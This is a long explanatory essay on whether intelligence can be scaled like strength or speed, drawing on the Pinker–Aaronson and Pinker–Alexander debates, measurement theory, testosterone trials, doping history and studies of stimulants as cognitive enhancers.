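# Can intelligence be scaled along a single dimension, as strength and speed can?

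## What is the steroid comparison, and what does it dispute?

In July 2022 Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, pointed out that anabolic steroids raise strength and speed, but nobody can scale them up until they produce Superman. He was objecting to the idea that intelligence is like strength or speed, which a body or a machine can have in larger or smaller amounts. People who write about AI often treat intelligence this way when they call one system more intelligent than another, and some of them expect future systems to be far more intelligent than any human being. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

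The comparison came out of a debate between Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, the company that made the language model GPT-3. The debate began in June with *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), which contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply. Two critics of GPT-3, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had been collecting its blunders. Pinker and Aaronson disagreed about whether "scaling", which means training larger networks on more data, would remove the blunders and lead to "artificial general intelligence".

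### Pinker's argument

Pinker thought the second half of that question ill-conceived. In the June essay, he complained that most descriptions of general intelligence either are circular ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained) or posit a mystical power to solve any problem. He proposed defining intelligence by what it does, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means performing computations that follow logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularity.

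The main argument is that a strategy can be called intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. Pinker, citing Hume, added that intelligence does not supply the goals, so something outside the system has to build them in. No physical system starts with complete knowledge of the laws of its world, either. An engineer who wants the best possible self-driving car has no reason to care whether it could also babysit. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring "better and better gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm.

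The weak step in Pinker's argument is the one from many goals to many intelligences. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that the same basketball player can work out strategies for both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and translate a language. We can't tell how many mechanisms these tasks require by counting the tasks. Pinker must also show that a mechanism good at one task is usually little help with the next, and only evidence about actual minds and machines can show that.

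Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence to counter Pinker's, so he offered the example of an Einstein whose mind runs a thousand times faster. Pinker was not persuaded, and warned against picturing intelligence as a "wonder stuff" that one mind can have more of than another. He argued similarly in a public conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. There he described intelligence as a gadget, an algorithm or set of algorithms that is good for certain problems in certain environments.

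Pinker made the steroid comparison a month later, in a reply to the writer Sarah Constantin that Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Constantin had asked why the quantity behind IQ scores, which Pinker defends as a measure of differences among people, should not still make sense well above the highest level yet seen in a human being. Pinker called IQ irrelevant to AI and compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". He argued that anyone can define a superpower by listing feats such as flight, enormous strength, X-ray vision, cold breath and near-invulnerability, and would recognise a being who could do them all, but that no single feature of a body would produce every item on the list. Steroids make athletes somewhat stronger and faster, which gives no reason to think that a larger dose would produce the other powers. Machines that fly and machines that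 see X-rays do exist, but each depends on its own technology, and calling these abilities superpowers does not help anyone understand them. Pinker added that he was not quibbling over the word, which he would use if he met a real Superman. He expects never to meet one, because people came up with Superman by imagining him, not by working out how bodies function.

The passage contains two objections that need different answers. The first is that a list of impressive feats need not have a single thing behind it. The second is that steroids increase both strength and speed, but only up to a point. This is a reason not to assume that whatever raises a creature's intelligence a little will also raise it a lot. It doesn't count against measuring intelligence on a scale, since strength and speed can be measured that way despite the limits of steroids.

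A commenter on the July exchange who signed as Sandro answered the objection about range. He wrote that engineers have already built machines of superhuman strength, so the idea is clear and possible, but that strength did not come from steroids. Human physiology limits what steroids can do, and nobody has found a comparable limit on the scaling of machine learning. This is a fair reply to the objection about range, though an undiscovered limit may still exist. It does not answer the objection about unity, because superhuman strength does not bring other powers with it. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, for example, but that does not enable it to see through walls.

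### A clear idea and a buildable thing

Aaronson disputed a different word, "incoherent", which Pinker had applied to superintelligence while granting that people could define it and would know it if they saw it. For Aaronson, being able to recognise a thing on sight is roughly what coherence means, and whether anyone can build it is a separate matter. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, though physics presumably forbids it, whereas a square circle is not. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, then Pinker's claim is about what physics and engineering allow, and no longer about the concept itself.

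On that ground, Aaronson thought the sceptic's position was weak. He asked readers to imagine a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, move around on a body and run on little energy, and natural selection did not shape it for algebraic number theory. Aaronson saw no reason to suppose that it comes anywhere near the limit of what is possible. He also doubted that superpowers are so fanciful, since the ability to summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen would have looked like a superpower to someone from a few centuries ago.

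Pinker objected to the test of recognition. He argued that a person could just as well claim to know what a square circle would look like, with four equal perpendicular sides and every point the same distance from the centre. He explained that he had meant "superintelligence" does not correspond to any single phenomenon in the world and is only a projection of what people can imagine.

Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what could be gained by bundling such different abilities into one machine, as though a single superpower lay behind them all. A single thing did lie behind them, because a general-purpose computer can run whatever program its users load. The example directly counters the objection about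 unity, since abilities that looked unrelated from outside turned out to share one mechanism. It doesn't show that intelligence is another such case, but it does show that the variety of abilities is no evidence against it.

Pinker's rejoinder turned from conceptual objections to practical ones. He agreed that it is foolish to declare what technology will never do, but thought it just as foolish to extrapolate from imagination without considering constraints, costs and benefits. In the 1960s people prophesied nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners. No law of physics rules them out, but nobody has one, and Pinker expects that nobody ever will, because they would be formidably hard to make and of doubtful use. He argued that surpassing humans at "everything" multiplies the difficulty by the number of tasks. Driving has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output, yet in 2022, after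 enormous investment, Pinker still judged superhuman driving to be years if not decades away. He credited the success so far to engineering aimed at driving in particular, not to building an AI with a high IQ.

Aaronson took most of this to be a disagreement about timing. He thought the nineteenth-century sceptic would have been right to warn computer designers how hard each function would be, but wrong to conclude that the finished machine made no sense. He also thought that the best self-driving prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to human drivers in safety. Events have since favoured him on driving. Waymo now runs a commercial taxi service without drivers, and it reports from its own analyses that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a car that can only drive, even if it drives better than a person, is the sort of gadget Pinker had in mind.

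### Two views of intelligence

Positions in this debate tend towards either a single-scale view or a many-abilities view. The single-scale view holds that minds of all kinds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On the many-abilities view, intelligence is a collection of separate abilities that no single number can sum up without arbitrary choices.

Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in driving, and another scores 50 in both. If the two subjects count equally, the first system has the higher average, 55 against 50. If driving counts double, the first system's average falls to about 43 and the second's stays at 50. Which system is "more intelligent" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. That choice doesn't affect the ranking when one system beats the other at everything, and it matters little if most systems that are good at one thing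 are good at the rest.

Pinker holds the many-abilities view. Aaronson is harder to classify, since he claims only that some possible minds would plainly count as superintelligent, which someone can believe without believing in a single scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, states the single-scale view more clearly. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

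Which view people hold affects which dangers they look for. Pinker argued in the June exchange that if intelligence is a mechanism, different systems pose different hazards, such as mass unemployment from one and fraud from another, and each hazard needs its own remedy. Someone who holds the single-scale view can also worry about a system that is more intelligent than humans overall.

The quarrel resumed in the autumn of 2026, this time between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had also taken part in the 2022 discussions. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and restated his case there. Among other things, he charged that believers in AI doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI and beyond. Alexander (2026), in *An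 Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point the series will pass the human level. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than that. He also reminded Pinker that in a 2022 essay Pinker had doubted that larger models would escape the blunders that Marcus and Davis kept finding. GPT-4 went on to do the simple sums that GPT-3 had got wrong. But Pinker had also written in that essay that a model free of the blunders would still be no evidence of progress towards general intelligence, whatever that is. In November Pinker (2026) answered Alexander at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

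### Three kinds of scale

Whether intelligence is "a quantity" depends on what we require of a quantity. The standard vocabulary comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured. Three of his kinds of scale matter here, and temperature illustrates all three.

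An ordinal scale gives only order. A person with no thermometer can still arrange three bowls of water from coldest to hottest by touch and label them 1, 2 and 3. The labels 1, 2 and 50 would work equally well, because the person knows only the order. The hardness scale for minerals is also ordinal, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, uses it to show how such numbers mislead. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

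An interval scale has equal steps. Bowls at 0, 30 and 60 degrees Celsius are at 32, 86 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit. The two gaps are equal in Celsius (30 and 30) and in Fahrenheit (54 and 54), so whether two differences are the same does not depend on the choice of thermometer. Whether one bowl is "twice as hot" as another does depend on it, since 60 is twice 30 but 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this is because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Stevens's notation, one may replace every value x on an interval scale with ax + b, where a is positive and b moves the zero.

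A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only harmless change to its numbers is multiplying them all by a constant. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two warmer bowls are at about 303 and 333, so the hotter one is 10% hotter, not 100%. Length, mass and duration also have ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that one plank is twice as long as another.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. Altman's formula requires more than a ranking. Suppose a model's score is the logarithm, to base 10, of the resources spent on it. If the scores only rank the models, we can replace each score s with 10 to the power s without changing any model's rank. "Intelligence" then rises in direct proportion to resources, so the ranking is consistent with both descriptions.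 Brock makes the same objection to another of Altman's phrases, "linearly increasing intelligence", which is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in intelligence.

### Four claims in one word

When people say that intelligence scales, they may be asserting any of four things:

1. Minds can be put in order, from less to more intelligent.
2. The gaps between them have sizes.
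3. The order continues beyond the human range.
4. One lever raises every ability at once.

The second claim presupposes the first, since a gap can have a size only if there is an order for it to lie in. Otherwise, the claims can be true or false independently. Steroids, as Pinker describes them, raise more than one ability, but their effect stops long before Superman. A drug or a training method could likewise, in principle, raise every mental ability together without ever taking anyone beyond the human range. Conversely, engineers might build a system that surpasses people at driving, then at diagnosis, then at proving theorems, by a separate effort each time, until no important task remained. The system would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though no single method would have raised all its abilities and there would be no unit for stating how far ahead it was.

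The disputants rely on different claims in the list. Alexander's argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9 uses order and continuation but doesn't depend on the size of the gaps. Altman's formula does depend on their size, and it names resources as the lever. Pinker's comparison to superpowers counts mainly against a common lever, and his comparison to steroids counts mainly against easy continuation. His remark that there are as many intelligences as goals casts doubt on whether intelligences can be ordered. Evidence for one of the four claims may not support another.

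## Are strength and speed single quantities, and how far can the body be enhanced?

Pinker's comparison treats strength and speed as things everyone agrees a body can have more of. This is right for single feats. A lift in kilograms and a sprint in metres per second are both measured on ratio scales, so one athlete can lift twice as much as another. A person's overall strength is harder to measure because it covers many lifts, grips and throws, and physics doesn't determine how to combine them. If a year of training takes someone's squat from 50 kg to 100 kg and their grip from 40 kg to 50 kg, the squat has doubled and the grip has risen by a quarter, but there is no answer to whether the person is now "twice as strong". Overall speed has the same problem, since the fastest runner over 100 metres would lose a marathon to thousands of people.

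### Strength as a bundle

Scott Alexander used this looseness to defend the word "intelligence". In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he answered the charge that people who worry about runaway AI must believe in intelligence as a Platonic essence. He argued that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations, and took strength as his example. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at free weights, weight machines, boxing and wrestling, and that he has better biceps and a better grip. Each of these comparisons splits into smaller ones, such as grip tested in a certain way on a certain day. People don't list them all in conversation because they are probably either all true or all false.

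Tyson is harder to compare with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tyson might win a boxing match while Schwarzenegger lifts more, and Alexander accepts that the question of who is stronger may then have no objective answer. He would consider "strength" a worthless concept if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither had anything to do with winning fights. He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein beats a toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading, but there may be no objective answer to whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven. Under this modest version of the single-scale view, minds that are far apart can be ranked because one does better on nearly every task and the weight given to each task hardly matters, but many close pairs remain unranked.

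Alexander compared two correlations to show that mental abilities are related to each other about as closely as physical ones are. By his figures, grip strength in the dominant hand correlates at 0.76 with grip strength in the other hand, and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72 with maths scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so grip strength in one hand accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other, and verbal scores account for about 52% of the variation in maths scores.

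The comparison is striking because squeezing with the left hand is much the same task as squeezing with the right, while reading a passage and solving an equation seem quite different. But good schooling and test-taking skill raise scores on both halves of the SAT. Alexander lists these among the reasons mental scores correlate, and they would raise the correlation between the two halves even if reading and algebra had little else in common.

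He also explained why different kinds of strength are correlated. Age and illness weaken every muscle, testosterone and steroids promote growth in every muscle, and people who love sport tend to train the whole body. Arm muscles are also similar to leg muscles and belong to the same body. These causes are all facts about animals, so they give no reason to expect that a machine with a strong arm will have strong legs.

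### Kinds of fitness

Researchers who run many kinds of fitness tests have found that several scores describe a person's fitness better than one. In *The Structure and Measurement of Physical Fitness* (1964), the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. He found nine factors, four of which were kinds of strength: static, as in squeezing a grip meter; explosive, as in jumping; dynamic, as in pull-ups; and trunk, as in leg lifts. The other five concerned flexibility, balance, coordination and stamina.

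Analyses of the decathlon, in which each athlete competes in ten events over two days, lead to similar divisions. *Estimation of factors contributing to level differences in Japanese university decathlon athletes* reports that most of them separate the 100 metres from the 1,500 metres, because the first depends on leg strength and rapid force and the second mostly on endurance. "Running" is therefore too broad a category. Age also affects the events differently. The review *Performance and Health in Combined Events* describes a study by Careau and colleagues of 2,625 decathlon and 3,266 heptathlon performances, which found that throwing improved as athletes grew older while running and jumping declined.

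Even when several factors are involved, an overall score may still predict a good deal. In the exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker made this point about IQ by comparing general intelligence among humans to the overall score in the pentathlon. He expected better swimmers to be better fencers and shooters too, on average, but thought we could learn nothing from this about how bodies work. His other example was a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system, presumably because more expensive cars have both, but nobody would try to improve the sound by enlarging the engine. Pinker and Alexander agree that the correlations exist, but Alexander thinks they are enough to make a concept useful, while Pinker denies that they reveal a mechanism anyone could scale up.

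### Trade-offs among the best

In 2002 Raoul Van Damme and colleagues at the University of Antwerp published a study in *Nature* that looked for a trade-off between sprinting and endurance in 600 world-class decathletes. Sprinting relies on fast muscle fibres, which tire quickly, and distance running relies on slower fibres that resist fatigue, so physiology predicts that an athlete with more of one kind should do worse in the other event. In the full group, though, athletes who did well in any one event tended to do well in all the others. The trade-off appeared when the researchers looked only at the 133 athletes with more than 8,000 points. In this group, the better sprinters were slightly worse at 1,500 metres, with a correlation of −0.21.

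Van Damme and colleagues concluded that differences in athletes' general quality had hidden a real trade-off between fast and slow muscle fibres. Some athletes run faster at every distance because they are healthier, better trained or more gifted. Comparing athletes of similar standing removes most of those differences and reveals the trade-off.

But selection alone can produce the same pattern. Imagine 100 athletes, one for every combination of a speed score from 1 to 10 and an endurance score from 1 to 10. Speed and endurance are uncorrelated in this group. A championship then admits only the ten athletes whose two scores add up to at least 17. Average endurance among them is 8.5 for those with a speed of 10, 9 for a speed of 9, 9.5 for a speed of 8, and 10 for a speed of 7. Athletes with a lower score in one ability need a higher score in the other to qualify, so the correlation among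 the ten is −0.5, even though speed has not reduced any athlete's endurance.

Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality*, raised this objection against the Antwerp study, along with others about its statistics. They then collected the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes. All 45 correlations between pairs of events were positive, from 0.2 to 0.84, and the weakest mostly involved the 1,500 metres. When they used a different method to subtract each athlete's general quality, most of the correlations were smaller than 0.1, and the one between the 100 and 1,500 metres was −0.07. They calculated that a change in the body that made an average college decathlete 42.7 seconds faster over 1,500 metres, enough to reach the top 2.5%, would slow the athlete's 100 metres by 0.064 seconds.

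Walker and Caddigan also warned against reading too much into "general quality". It may come from training and diet or from the way the body is built, and the correlations cannot separate these causes. Walker simulated scores in ten events using two separate bodily traits, each of which affected five events, plus a weak outside influence on six of them. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, gave all ten events weights of the same sign. This made it look as though one general athletic ability affected all ten events, though Walker had not included one. The same could happen with any set of scores that all correlate, including mental test scores.

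Studies of combined events also disagree about whether all-rounders do better. Van Damme and colleagues reported that decathletes with one outstanding event had lower averages across all ten. In reply, Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005) analysed data on 92 Olympic decathletes in *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* and concluded that success requires uniformly high performance. However, *Structural Analysis of Women's Heptathlon* reported that elite specialists averaged 6,518 points and elite generalists 6,349, and attributed the difference to a scoring formula that weights the seven events unevenly. Officials have to decide how many centimetres of high jump equal a second in the 800 metres, and changing the scoring table could change who wins.

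So it is easy to rank Tyson against a grandmother, but when the contestants are all excellent, the ranking depends on the weights someone chooses, as it did for the two imaginary systems scored on mathematics and driving.

### What testosterone does, dose by dose

Steroids are the means of enhancement in Pinker's comparison, and researchers have measured their effect on strength. Bhasin and colleagues (1996), in *The effects of supraphysiologic doses of testosterone on muscle size and strength*, randomly assigned 43 healthy men to weekly injections of either 600 mg of testosterone or a placebo for ten weeks. Half the groups also lifted weights three times a week. Among the men who did not exercise, those on testosterone gained 9 kg on the bench press and 16 kg on the squat, while those on placebo lost 1 kg on the bench press and gained 3 kg on the squat. The men who took testosterone and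 trained gained 22 kg on the bench press and 38 kg on the squat, along with about 6 kg of fat-free mass. The researchers saw no change in mood or behaviour.

Bhasin and colleagues (2001), in *Testosterone dose-response relationships in healthy young men*, tested how the effect varies with the dose. They used a second drug to shut down the natural testosterone of 61 men aged 18 to 35, then replaced it with weekly injections of 25, 50, 125, 300 or 600 mg for 20 weeks. At the three highest doses, fat-free mass rose by 3.4, 5.2 and 7.9 kg. There is no ceiling in these figures, since the step from 300 to 600 mg added nearly as much per milligram as the step from 125 to 300.

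| Weekly dose | Lowest testosterone level between injections (ng/dl) | Gain in fat-free mass |
|---|---|---|
| 125 mg | 542 | 3.4 kg |
| 300 mg | 1,345 | 5.2 kg |
| 600 mg | 2,370 | 7.9 kg |

Leg strength, leg power, muscle volume and haemoglobin also rose with testosterone levels. Sexual function, mood and visual-spatial cognition did not change significantly at any dose. Storer and colleagues (2003), in *Testosterone dose-dependently increases maximal voluntary strength and leg power*, found that at the same doses the men's muscles tired as quickly as before and produced no more force per unit of volume. The men had become stronger by growing more muscle of the same quality. The drug therefore increased the leg's strength and power but not its resistance to fatigue.

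Storer and colleagues described the gains in strength and power as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the testosterone level goes with roughly the same gain. Altman's formula for AI has the same shape, with computing resources in place of testosterone. A logarithmic curve never reaches a maximum, but each equal gain requires twice as large an increase as the last, so the total gain depends on how many doublings are practical. Testosterone allows very few, because harm rises with the dose. HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, fell as testosterone levels rose. The trade newspaper MDedge reported many side effects at 600 mg and a substantial number at 300 mg.

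### Drugs at the top of sport

The men in these trials were ordinary volunteers, who had plenty of room to improve. The longest trial on elite athletes took place in East Germany. Franke and Berendonk (1997), in *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes*, used secret files that survived the fall of the state to show that, from 1966 on, hundreds of physicians and scientists took part in a government programme of doping research and treatment. East Germans won ten gold medals at each of the 1983 and 1987 world athletics championships. The united German team won five in 1991, the year Germany brought in strict testing, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. But much else changed in Germany in those years, and medals exaggerate the effect of a drug, since a runner who improves by 1% may move from fifth place to first.

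In May 2026 the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas openly tested how far drugs could improve athletic performance. The founder had promised to "redefine human limits" (Bangor University, *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport*, 2026). Of the 42 sprinters, swimmers and weightlifters, about 90% were taking testosterone and 79% human growth hormone, according to the organisers' figures (Irish Examiner, *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*, 2026). One athlete beat a world record across the 22 events. Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds or about a third of one per cent faster than the old record, in a suit that official competitions ban. Three winners said they had taken no drugs. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, against a world record of 9.58 (Mata, *Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026).

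Supporters can point out that thirteen athletes set 21 personal bests, on average 6.4 years after their previous ones. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works but Youth Works Better* (2026) took this as evidence that the drugs improve performance. Sky Sports' *Enhanced Games* noted that many of the competitors had already retired or were arguably past their best, which makes the event a poor test of what drugs could do for an athlete at the peak. Undetected dopers may also have set some official records, so those records are not a reliable measure of what athletes can do without drugs. Still, the drugs seem to have improved performance within the known human range, and at best they took one swimmer slightly beyond it.

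### Why bodies reach limits

Muscles depend on the rest of the body, and steroids do not strengthen every part equally. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told the German broadcaster DW that drugs which build muscle leave tendons and joints no stronger, so the extra force can cause crippling injuries. The heart also has to supply the larger muscles with blood, and anabolic steroids have long been associated with cardiovascular disease.

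Geometry sets another limit. The force a muscle can exert depends on its cross-section, which is an area, while the weight of a body depends on its volume. If a person became twice as tall, twice as wide and twice as deep, their muscles would be four times as strong, but they would weigh eight times as much. Relative to body weight, they would be half as strong. World records in the snatch, a lift in which the athlete raises the bar overhead in one movement, show the effect on a small scale. Mata's figures for three men's weight classes are these:

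| Weight class | World record | Record divided by body weight |
|---|---|---|
| 79 kg | 166 kg | 2.10 |
| 94 kg | 182 kg | 1.94 |
| 110 kg | 196 kg | 1.78 |

Larger bodies also have more trouble losing heat. Working muscles turn most of their energy into heat, which the body loses through its skin. The doubled person would have eight times as much muscle producing heat but only four times as much skin to lose it through. An elephant copes with its size because it has different proportions from a mouse, including pillar-like legs and large ears that shed heat, so making a mouse grow larger would not turn it into an elephant.

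### Forklifts and cars

Engineers got past these limits long ago by using machines instead of muscle. An ordinary forklift raises two or three tonnes, about four to six times the heaviest deadlift on record. A car at 110 km/h travels nearly three times as fast as the average speed of the world's best 100-metre run. The forklift lifts with pressurised fluid and the car rolls on wheels, so neither relies on tendons, which can tear. Both are limited by the strength of steel and the cooling of engines, but those limits are far above the human ones.

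This supports Sandro's reply to Pinker about range, and by the same reasoning, the human brain's limits need not apply to a computer. It doesn't answer Pinker's objection about unity, since a forklift is useless for nearly everything else its driver does. A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten complained that people imagine AI as an enlarged person, which is like thinking of a car as a "superhorse" or an aeroplane as a "superbird". The commenter expected AI to have some abilities far beyond any human's and to lack others entirely.

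Engines complicate Pinker's side of the comparison, because more power can improve several of a machine's abilities at once. The same diesel engine can drive a lorry, a pump or a crane, and its power has a unit and a true zero. A more powerful engine can improve a lorry's acceleration, its speed uphill and the load it can pull. It will not improve the brakes or make the lorry fly, which take separate design work. Alexander recalled that AI researchers used to mock the belief in general intelligence by likening it to thinking that a car was made of horsepower and needed no pistons or spark plugs. He replied that OpenAI tried something close to that, adding computing power and data to a fairly simple design, and that many abilities improved together.

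## Do drugs, selection or gene changes raise intelligence as steroids raise strength?

A drug that improved every mental ability at once would show that there is at least one way to raise intelligence as a whole. The usual candidates are stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Many healthy students and workers take the same drugs to try to think better. Journalists have called them "brain steroids", though *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that such metaphors exaggerate what the drugs do.

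### Stimulants and test scores

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a stimulant or a placebo before laboratory tests. To compare results across tests, it divided each difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks effects that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

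| Task | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recalling material | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustaining attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating items held in memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Remembering locations | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
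| Ignoring distractions | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

An overall effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The two large figures for dextroamphetamine come from two or three studies each and are very uncertain. The plausible range for sustained attention is −0.40 to 2.55.

A drug that raised mental abilities in general should have similar figures throughout its column. Methylphenidate doesn't, since it helps recall and sustained attention but does almost nothing for switching, and the differences among its effects are larger than chance would easily produce. The differences in the modafinil column could be due to chance, but the drug's overall effect is too small to matter much. Roberts and colleagues also had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable figures. Many of those papers reported no effect, so the true averages may be lower. *Enhancement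 stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that was large enough to detect moderate effects but found none across numerous measures of memory, creativity and mental control.

Simple tests may hide a drug's benefit, however, if rested volunteers already score close to full marks and have little room to improve. PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) reported this argument from a team that had reviewed the modafinil trials. Once the team allowed for this ceiling, the benefits looked stronger and extended to attention, learning and memory. If the team is right, the drugs should show larger benefits on harder tasks.

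### Stimulants and harder problems

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 adults to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could hold, given each item's weight and value. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are one of 6 kg worth £66 and two of 5 kg worth £50 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram, which is the 6 kg one. That leaves no room for another item and gives a total of £66, whereas the two 5 kg items are worth £100 together. A dozen items can be combined in thousands of ways, so a person needs to search systematically.

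Each participant had four sessions, one on each of the three stimulants and one on a placebo, and attempted eight such problems twice in each session. Participants found the best answer about half the time. The drugs did not significantly change that rate, but they slightly lowered the average value of the knapsacks. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they moved items in and out about seven more times per problem. Each move added less value than on placebo, and the first full knapsack people tried was closer to a random selection.

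The drugs also changed who did well. People whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to be less productive than average on a drug, while weaker performers improved, apparently because they put in more time. Bowman and colleagues could not predict from standard laboratory tests who would improve and who would get worse. The study had 40 participants, so this individual pattern needs replicating. On average, though, participants tried harder but searched worse, which is hard to reconcile with a general increase in ability.

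Chess players also slow down on stimulants, but the effect on their play is more favourable. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke, Patrik Gränsmark and colleagues had 39 men play 3,059 fifteen-minute games against a computer program set to each player's strength. Players on modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, and none of the drugs improved results over all the games. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, scores on modafinil and methylphenidate were higher than on placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) compares the gain to having the white pieces in every game, or to rising from about 5,000th in the world to 3,500th.

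That comparison favors the drugs, because they caused some of the losses it leaves out. The remaining games include the benefit of slow thinking but not the losses it led to. The extra thought could still help on tasks without a strict time limit, though that would be an advantage in patience more than in chess skill.

In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) tested the use students care about most, which is doing better in exams. They asked 75 university students to study four short texts and sit an exam on them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The title is a little too firm, because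 groups of 25 are too small to tell the gap between the highest group and the placebo group from chance. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the gains in recall that Roberts and colleagues found. The trial does make a large improvement unlikely.

### Correcting a shortage

Stimulants may have only modest effects because most healthy people are already close to the best level of dopamine signalling. Both methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine increase the activity of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. *Neural basis for individual differences in the attention-enhancing effects of methylphenidate* explains that performance is best at a moderate level of dopamine signalling and worse above or below it. Someone who starts below that level can gain from a dose, but someone already near it may gain nothing or get worse. In the testosterone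 dose trials, by contrast, young men kept adding muscle even when their testosterone was far above normal.

*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in brain scans, cognitive tests and parent-reported school grades from 11,875 American children. Children who had taken a stimulant that morning showed differences in brain networks linked to wakefulness and reward, but no significant differences in the attention networks. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Stimulants were associated with better grades and test scores only among children who had ADHD or slept too little, but with reactions about a tenth of a second faster among children in general. The researchers did not assign the drugs, so the school results could partly reflect which families use them. An experiment with five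 healthy adults reproduced the changes in the brain networks. *Doping in chess*, a German article from 2026, also concludes that the memory gains in some studies probably come from better concentration, and that all the effects are stronger in tired people.

So today's stimulants are poor counterparts to steroids. Testosterone made men stronger by adding muscle, whereas a stimulant makes the same brain more awake and motivated. Their failure doesn't rule out a drug or genetic change that alters how the brain grows, but it raises the question of why human brains are not already better.

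### Why has evolution not done it already?

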